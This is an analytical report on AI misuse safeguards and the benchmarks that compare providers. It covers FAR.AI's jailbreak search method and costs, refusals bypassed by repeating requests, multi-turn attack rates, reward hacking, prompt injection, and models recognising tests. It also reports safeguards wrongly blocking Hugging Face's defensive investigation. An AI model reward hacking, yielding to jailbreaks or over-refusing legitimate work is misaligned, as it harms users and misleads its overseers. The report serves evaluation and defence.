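Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score, 150, when it appeared in August 2025. By late May 2026, at least six organisations had a model that scored 150 or more: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot. Z.ai fell short by less than a tenth of a point, well within the uncertainty in the scores. The index measures general ability, so it gives only a rough idea of how many of these models could help with a particular attack.

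Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The table draws on Epoch AI's May analysis and a later one listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It also uses *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

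| Measurement in 2026 | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, May | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attack, best open model | Nearly 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch, October | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

For its May figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong,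 finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in cyber ability, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks. The attack on one network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's best February model on the short tasks, a lag of about four months, and its November 2025 model on the networks, a lag of about seven. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. In its tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI warns that the lag may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

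Other tests give conflicting results. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known software flaws into working attacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November the security firm A Security found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash better than five closed models at finding planted flaws in web applications. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI and included cheaper models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the test doesn't show that DeepSeek has caught up with the strongest closed models. An open-weight model can also match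 closed ones on one kind of attack and be far behind on another, and a single figure for its lag in months hides that difference.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a closed provider's safeguards protect against people who are willing to wait. If the lag is still the six to seven months that Epoch measured in October, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear around March or April 2027. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

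Hardware requirements delay some attackers. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla's report says that the model is open but that most people who have it can't run it. The best open-weight models that fit on one server or one graphics processor are considerably weaker. An attacker can rent access from a hosting company, but that company could check its customers and run classifiers, which would restore some of the layers that the developer gave up.

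### DeepSeek's missing safety tests

It can be hard to find out how well the weakest provider tests its models. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it claimed performance close to that of the leading American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's system card. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer has to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing its weights.

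Outsiders have since tested one successor, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The results don't show whether DeepSeek itself tested V4-Pro for dangerous abilities or what it would have done about a bad result. DeepSeek had still not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. Other open-weight developers have similar weaknesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block any offensive cyber requests.

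Oversight may not cover open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

### The marginal-risk argument

A developer may argue that releasing its model adds little danger because rivals already offer the same abilities. This marginal-risk argument can be correct for a single release. If anyone can download an unguarded model that is just as good at writing exploits, filters on a second model stop few attackers and still hinder honest users.

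The argument that holding back alone would achieve little becomes misleading when several developers use it. Suppose two developers have equally capable models with no safeguards, and either model alone would add 0.02 attacks a year. Once one is available, the other adds almost nothing, so each developer can truthfully make the argument. But if both held back, they would avoid the full 0.02 attacks a year.

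The baseline for judging added risk also changes with each release. Suppose each one raises the total risk by 10%. Every developer can call its own addition small, but after ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. By then the total may have passed any reasonable limit, even though no single release looked like the cause.

A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this drift, because a rival's release doesn't make the next model look safer. But a developer can't use it to judge whether holding back would help, so developers should estimate both the total risk and how much they add to it.

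It also matters whether the rival's release can be reversed. Downloaded weights can't be recalled, but a rival with a weak filter on a hosted model could fix it next week. If a developer loosens its own safeguards in the meantime, attackers can switch to its model after the fix.

The developer also has to show that the rival's model is equivalent, and a rival's announcements are poor evidence of this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. But in the government test of exploit writing, K3 scored less than half the average for American models. A developer that used Moonshot's claim as its baseline for cyber risk would have greatly overestimated the capabilities attackers already had.

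### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI wrote a version of this argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

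Requiring an announcement is valuable because outsiders could then challenge the decision. The comparison with the rival is a weak condition. If the rival stops 50% of attempts, OpenAI could meet the condition by stopping 60%, even if it had originally needed to stop 95%. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and a series of small increases in risk could each pass. The clause may also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, and that its chief scientist wanted to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

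Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models.

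That is a reasonable fear, but a developer can seldom be sure how far ahead it is, and every company in a close race could use the same reasoning to keep going. Transformer similarly warned that DeepSeek's apparent neglect of safety with V3.2 strengthened the case for American companies to race and cut corners. The least careful developer can then weaken protection both through its own model and through what it leads others to do.

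Anthropic hopes that influence also works in the other direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that in a world with many capable developers, the risks depend heavily on what safeguards each one builds and how it tests them. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set this example, which induces others to race too, and that it could set the example from second place. Both effects seem real. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, though it has so far delivered only part of it.

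Anthropic has also delayed work when its policy may not have required it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait may partly reflect how long the company thinks it can hold off if other developers don't.

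### What small providers can afford

A small provider might accept all of this and still be unable to pay for a large company's safety stack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That is expensive, but it scales with how much computing a company does, so it doesn't put small providers at a special disadvantage. Other costs hardly depend on a company's size. To use invented numbers, if safety staff, red-teaming and an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a provider that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

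The largest developers keep raising the standard of testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company completed in October 2026. The goal was for the system to find jailbreaks of the biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty combined. A small provider couldn't easily build such a system, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish it, since criminals could use it too. Anthropic could instead offer to run the system on other providers' models and report the results in confidence.

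Running existing tests is much cheaper than designing them. One long run on AISI's simulated networks costs an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building the networks is expensive because it takes expertise, but governments could pay for that once and test many providers' models. Small providers can also reuse published methods, such as putting a probe that takes little compute in front of a larger classifier, or the data filter that O'Brien and colleagues released with their code.

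Many small providers don't need a full stack of safety measures, because their models can't do anything very dangerous. But a start-up that adapts a strong open-weight model gets most of that model's abilities without paying for the original training, so company size is a poor measure of risk. It would make more sense to base requirements on what the model can do. Cost doesn't explain every gap either. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has no published framework, though it belongs to one of the world's largest technology companies.

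### Whether wide access helps defenders

In a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, disputed the view that every additional capable model is a danger. They accepted that open-weight models bring distinct risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'.

The attack on Hugging Face supports them. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's attempt to investigate because they misclassified it as an attempt to write an exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The Next Web reports that these included GLM-5.2, and that Clem Delangue, the company's chief, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Price also matters. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач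 по взлому сетей* reports that a simulated attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with an OpenAI model, so defenders with small budgets can test their own networks far more often.

Attackers get the same discount, and they may be able to use it faster. Henry Papadatos, a critic of Delangue's argument, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw even after defenders have repaired it. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed outside its assigned task more often than the other models, which is a problem for a security team with limited permission but hardly matters to a criminal.

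The case for wide access is therefore strongest where defenders can act quickly on what a model finds, as when a software company patches its own servers. It is weaker for biology, where a model might speed up vaccine design but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Closed providers could meet part of the defenders' need by giving a company under attack approval within hours to use a less restricted model. That would have given Hugging Face an alternative to open weights, although smaller victims might not know whom to ask.

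## Comparing providers with shared benchmarks and minimum standards

If attackers can pick the least protected of several capable models, buyers and regulators need to know which one that is. Developers' own reports rarely help, because each company tests its models in its own way and usually compares a new model only with its predecessor. Outside groups have therefore begun to assess many companies using the same method.

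Some groups that compare AI companies attack the models and count the harmful answers. Others score the documents in which companies explain how they will manage risk, or check how much each company has published about its models and practices. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another, for example if it has excellent filters but publishes nothing about them, or publishes a careful plan but doesn't follow it.

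### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can combine into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500.

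The attacks carried 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests seek technical details with little legitimate use, and half make their harmful purpose obvious. Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers narrowed the attacks down separately for each model and field:

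1. They tried each attack with eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining attacks with 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the attacks that were left with all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them (54 requests) counted as a universal jailbreak.

An attack had to reach 75% in only one of the five fields to count.

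| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 6% of random attacks were universal against Grok and about 2% against Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% for the expert. But the expert's attacks succeeded most in the same fields as the random ones, so FAR.AI could probably have ranked these models without an expert.

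FAR.AI's announcements are less precise than its technical report. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds together the two columns for Grok to count 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks. Many of these share building blocks, and Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates in their own detailed cost estimates. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every field. That seems to overstate the result, because neither search found an attack on Grok 4.5 that passed the 75% mark in biology. The expert had found ten such attacks against the previous version, Grok 4.3, so xAI may have strengthened its biological safeguards in particular.

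### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are what FAR.AI paid to use each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak but must check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who screens each candidate on a few requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. For cyberattacks with Grok, this estimate is $206, compared with a simple average of $24. An attacker who skips the screening and tests every candidate in full would pay $954. The models rank the same under all these assumptions, so the ranking deserves more confidence than any of the dollar amounts.

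The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They count only the charges for using the model, not the attacker's time or the trouble of replacing banned accounts. They also depend on the developer's prices, so if a company doubled its charges, its model would appear twice as expensive to break with no change to its safeguards.

The $14,200 for Claude and GPT, by contrast, is a minimum expected cost. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still be universal jailbreaks, by the rule for clean test results given earlier. A pool of 100 million combinations could then contain up to about 300,000 of them. An attacker searching at random would need to try more than 300 candidates on average to find one, and Timm and colleagues convert such a limit into a minimum expected cost. The true cost could be far higher, or the pool may contain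 no universal jailbreak.

This minimum depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it ran ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, the minimum would rise about tenfold, even though the models would be no safer. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model and field in which they found no universal jailbreak, so readers can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

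### Errors by the automated grader

There were too many answers for people to read, hundreds of thousands, so FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade them. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the harmful request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details the researchers had listed in advance.

To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers themselves, then reviewed the 84 where they and the grader disagreed. The grader had wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (23.6%).

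The grader's misses affect the result much more than its false alarms. An attack needs 54 successes in 72 requests to count as universal, and one that never worked would get only one or two from false alarms. But if the grader misses 23.6% of harmful answers, an attack that works on every request will appear to work on about 76% of them, just above the 75% threshold. In biology the miss rate was 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and not count as universal.

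The grader's misses can't be spread this evenly in practice, because hundreds of attacks passed the mark, including the ten against Grok 4.3 in biology. It probably recognises clear-cut answers and misses borderline ones. Still, the calculation gives good reason to distrust the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology more than their presence in other fields.

Timm and colleagues argue that the successful attacks their grader missed don't affect the comparison between models. This is very likely right for the overall ranking, since the grader found hundreds of jailbreaks on one side and none on the other. However, they could not measure the grader's miss rate on the strongest models, because the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models, contained no successful attacks.

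### A minimum standard based on existing defences

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if nobody can use the listed attack methods, or simple combinations of them, to reliably get practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks.

Passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, because the standard leaves out many attacks, other kinds of misuse and all unintended behaviour. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these cost much more to run, but they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that passed. The 75% mark is also lenient, because an attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal.

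Failing is much stronger evidence than passing. The attacks come largely from public sources, and other developers already use publicly described defences that stop them. A company whose model fails can't plausibly claim that the problem was unknown or had no solution. But a failure doesn't show how much harm would follow, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct.

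A minimum based on what competitors already do is achievable, but it can't require a defence that nobody has adopted, even when the risk warrants one. A developer could also pass by refusing too many requests, because FAR.AI's scores don't penalise refusing honest users.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would give developers a strong reason to fix known weaknesses. But a government would need results for the version it plans to buy, and all four companies have since released newer models. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

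### Everyday harms

AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, covers twelve categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, breaches of privacy and unqualified specialist advice. This range matters because most users will never ask a model about nerve agents, but some will ask about suicide, fraud or a former partner's private life.

The first version of MLCommons's benchmark has 24,000 prompts, and the organization keeps half of them secret for official tests. Automated evaluators count the answers that break the benchmark's rules, and each system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires fewer than one violation per 1,000 answers. The other grades depend on how the system compares with reference models available at the time. The first results ranged from Poor to Very Good.

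The grade is most useful to a business that wants to know how a model will treat ordinary customers, and much less useful for predicting how it will respond to people who keep trying to get a harmful answer. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) points out that AILuminate and similar benchmarks use single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one prompt and scores one answer. MLCommons has since begun work on a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

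Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with single-prompt attacks and with attacks that continued over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single prompt and 73% in longer conversations. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25%. Attacks on Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in longer conversations than with a single prompt, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest longer-conversation rate of any model tested, at about 8%. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results could therefore reject the model that best resisted longer attacks.

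### Scoring the written policies

Tests like these show what a model does now, whereas a safety framework is supposed to set out what the company will do when its next model is more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, rates twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

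Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100%, depending on how fully the framework addresses it. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. The study publishes the reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

The twelve companies' overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and none exceeds 50% in any of the four areas. Nearly all score zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and seven score zero on internal audit. All score below 25% on stating how much risk they will tolerate. This last gap is the most serious because, without a stated limit, nobody can check whether a company's safeguards keep risk low enough.

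Four of the companies also appear in FAR.AI's test.

| Company | Framework, overall | Framework, risk treatment | Universal jailbreaks found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 18 |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 63 |

Among the four companies, those with better frameworks also had stronger safeguards. This is too small a sample to establish a link, because the results would line up like this about one time in twelve even if the two measures were unrelated.

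A company can also behave badly even though its framework scores well. SaferAI's researchers assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company can earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also don't check whether companies keep their promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share such results. An earlier draft of that framework contained specific thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

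A rating can also underrate a company that does more than it writes down. SaferAI's researchers reply that companies should document such practices publicly, which is reasonable if outsiders are expected to rely on them.

SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but someone else should check that score. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

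### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, tries to grade companies' safety work as a whole in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey the institute sent to the companies.

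The previous edition, from December 2025, covered eight companies. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI to D− for Alibaba Cloud.

The index covers more than a company's framework, including its research and safety reports, so it can rank companies differently from a rating of frameworks alone. SaferAI's researchers, who don't count that research or those reports, score Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and makes firmer commitments on monitoring. The index has rated Google DeepMind higher. The two results can both be right because they are based on different evidence.

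A low grade is hard to interpret, however. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Any of the four could have poor safeguards, or decent ones that it doesn't discuss. Companies aren't entitled to the benefit of the doubt, but a customer deciding whether to use a model needs to know which explanation is true. The individual indicators are more useful for that than the overall grade.

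### Measuring disclosure by itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, avoids this confusion by measuring only disclosure. The researchers give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as saying where its training data came from, how it tested the model, or how people use it.

In the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of this fall may reflect changes to the indicators and the companies covered, so it doesn't prove that the same companies became much more secretive.

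The index measures disclosure, so it rightly gives companies points even for publishing alarming results. IBM's score therefore doesn't show that its models are the safest, and IBM isn't among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI's researchers rated. Disclosure is valuable mainly because other people can use it. Without it, SaferAI's researchers would have nothing to score, and the Safety Index's reviewers would depend on the survey.

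### Why leaderboards disagree

Tests that seem to measure the same thing can produce contradictory rankings. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, a security company's research arm, place GPT-5.4 fourth for security. The *LLM rankings* from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, list it as the riskiest model, with 36% of attacks succeeding.

The two groups use different attacks, and 0DIN doesn't appear to use the same number for every model. It tried 1,385 on GPT-5.4 and 1,683 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the extra attacks were easier to resist, Gemini would look safer relative to GPT-5.4 than it is.

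Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's tests, attacks over several turns succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on. The researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning setting, where models are generally harder to jailbreak. Customers who choose a lower reasoning setting may therefore get even weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

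Rankings also depend on which danger is being tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a newer set of 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, the red-teaming company that tested Astra. Several concern agents. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. Another measures prompt injection.

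| Model | Rate of reward hacking | Compromised by prompt injection within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open-weight) | – | 94.3% |

iAfrica doesn't report the figures for the cells with a dash. Google has both the best result for prompt injection and the worst in the table for reward hacking, but the two figures belong to different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from a cheaper line than Argon, so this comparison can't show whether Google neglects one danger or just protects its cheaper models less.

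Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks. Nvidia's very poor result for prompt injection suggests that the partnership hasn't made Gray Swan lenient towards it, though a company that helps design a test may still learn how to do well on it.

Some results do agree across leaderboards. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest, as FAR.AI had done using different attacks. A buyer can take a result seriously when independent testers agree about the extremes, but small differences in the middle of a table probably mean little.

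### Training to the test

F5 Labs' later ranking puts Grok 4.7 third, only two versions after Grok 4.5 came last. An outsider can't tell from the score whether xAI improved its safeguards substantially or trained the model on attacks like the ones F5 Labs uses, which could leave it just as weak against other attacks.

Developers already fix specific attacks once those attacks become widely known. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies of public attacks to work poorly, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas.

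FAR.AI sensibly gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses, but this adds to the difficulty. A developer could use the report to build better general defences or only to block the attacks it describes, and either would improve the developer's result if FAR.AI repeated the test.

Secret test prompts help to tell the two apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 500 public prompts and 10% of 500 secret ones of the same difficulty. That is 10 failures against 50, a difference too large to be due to chance. The developer has probably trained on the public prompts, and the 10% is the better estimate of how the model handles new ones. MLCommons has both public and secret prompts for AILuminate, as does the data company Scale AI for its own benchmark, described in *Fortress*.

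Secret test questions don't stay secret indefinitely. To test a hosted model, the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where staff could in principle collect them. Testers can ask the developer to agree not to store or train on the prompts, but they also need a supply of new ones.

### When a safety score measures ability

A safety benchmark can also reward general capability. If a test asks which of four actions is the most ethical, a more capable model will usually score higher because it understands the question better, whether or not it would behave ethically. A developer could then present each larger model as an advance in safety. According to Cisco, analyses of many benchmarks have found that safety scores often correlate more strongly with capability than with safety itself.

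Resistance to attack seems to be an exception. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. FAR.AI's results fit this, since all four models it tested were flagships and two were easy to break. Companies therefore can't expect their safeguards to improve automatically as their models do.

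A weak model can also look safe because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous. This safety is real, as with a model trained on filtered data, but it disappears if the next version knows more. Testers can guard against both mistakes by publishing each model's general ability beside its safety score and comparing models of similar ability.

Models also increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, as Bengio and colleagues report. This should distort FAR.AI's results less than Gray Swan's tests of agents, because an attacker can send a chat model exactly the same text as a tester.

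### Keeping the comparison useful

Benchmarks need regular revision because attacks, defences and models all change. Since January 2025, Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard based on 1,000 human-written prompts, has carried a notice that it is out of date. Retiring an old test is better than letting companies keep advertising their scores on it.

Revising a test makes progress harder to see, however. If a model scores 90% on last year's test and its successor scores 80% on a harder one, the scores don't show which model is safer. SaferAI's researchers avoid this problem by keeping their method fixed, while FAR.AI plans to revise both its method and its standard. A tester can get most of the benefits of both approaches by running the old and new versions on the same models for one edition, which shows how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

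Testers should also count mistaken refusals. Scale AI pairs every harmful prompt in its Fortress benchmark with a similar harmless one and publishes separate scores for harmful answers and mistaken refusals.

SaferAI's researchers want companies to publish a log of changes to their written policies, with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise.

### Which instrument answers which question

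A hospital choosing a chatbot should look at different results from a ministry worried about terrorism. This checklist matches common questions to the best tools for answering them.

| Question | Where to look | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone cheaply get help with weapons or hacking by using known kinds of attack? | FAR.AI's leaderboard | Whether stronger attackers would succeed |
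| Has the developer left out defences that its competitors already use? | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Whether those defences are enough |
| How does the model answer ordinary users' risky questions? | AILuminate | How it responds to people who keep trying |
| Does the model refuse too many harmless requests? | Fortress | How often this happens in a particular business |
| Does an agent cheat, or obey instructions planted by strangers? | Gray Swan's tracker | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
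| What has the company promised to do about future models? | SaferAI's framework scores | Whether it will keep its promises |
| How does the company's safety work compare as a whole? | The AI Safety Index | Whether a rival's low grade reflects bad practice or silence |
| Does the company publish enough for others to check? | The Transparency Index | Whether what it publishes is reassuring |
| Do the safeguards cover all of the company's models and traffic? | None of these, so ask for an external audit | Whatever the auditor couldn't see |

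Before relying on any of these results, a buyer should check that the test is recent and that it used the same model version and settings the buyer will use. A result for Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting is weak evidence of how Grok 4.7 will behave at a faster one.
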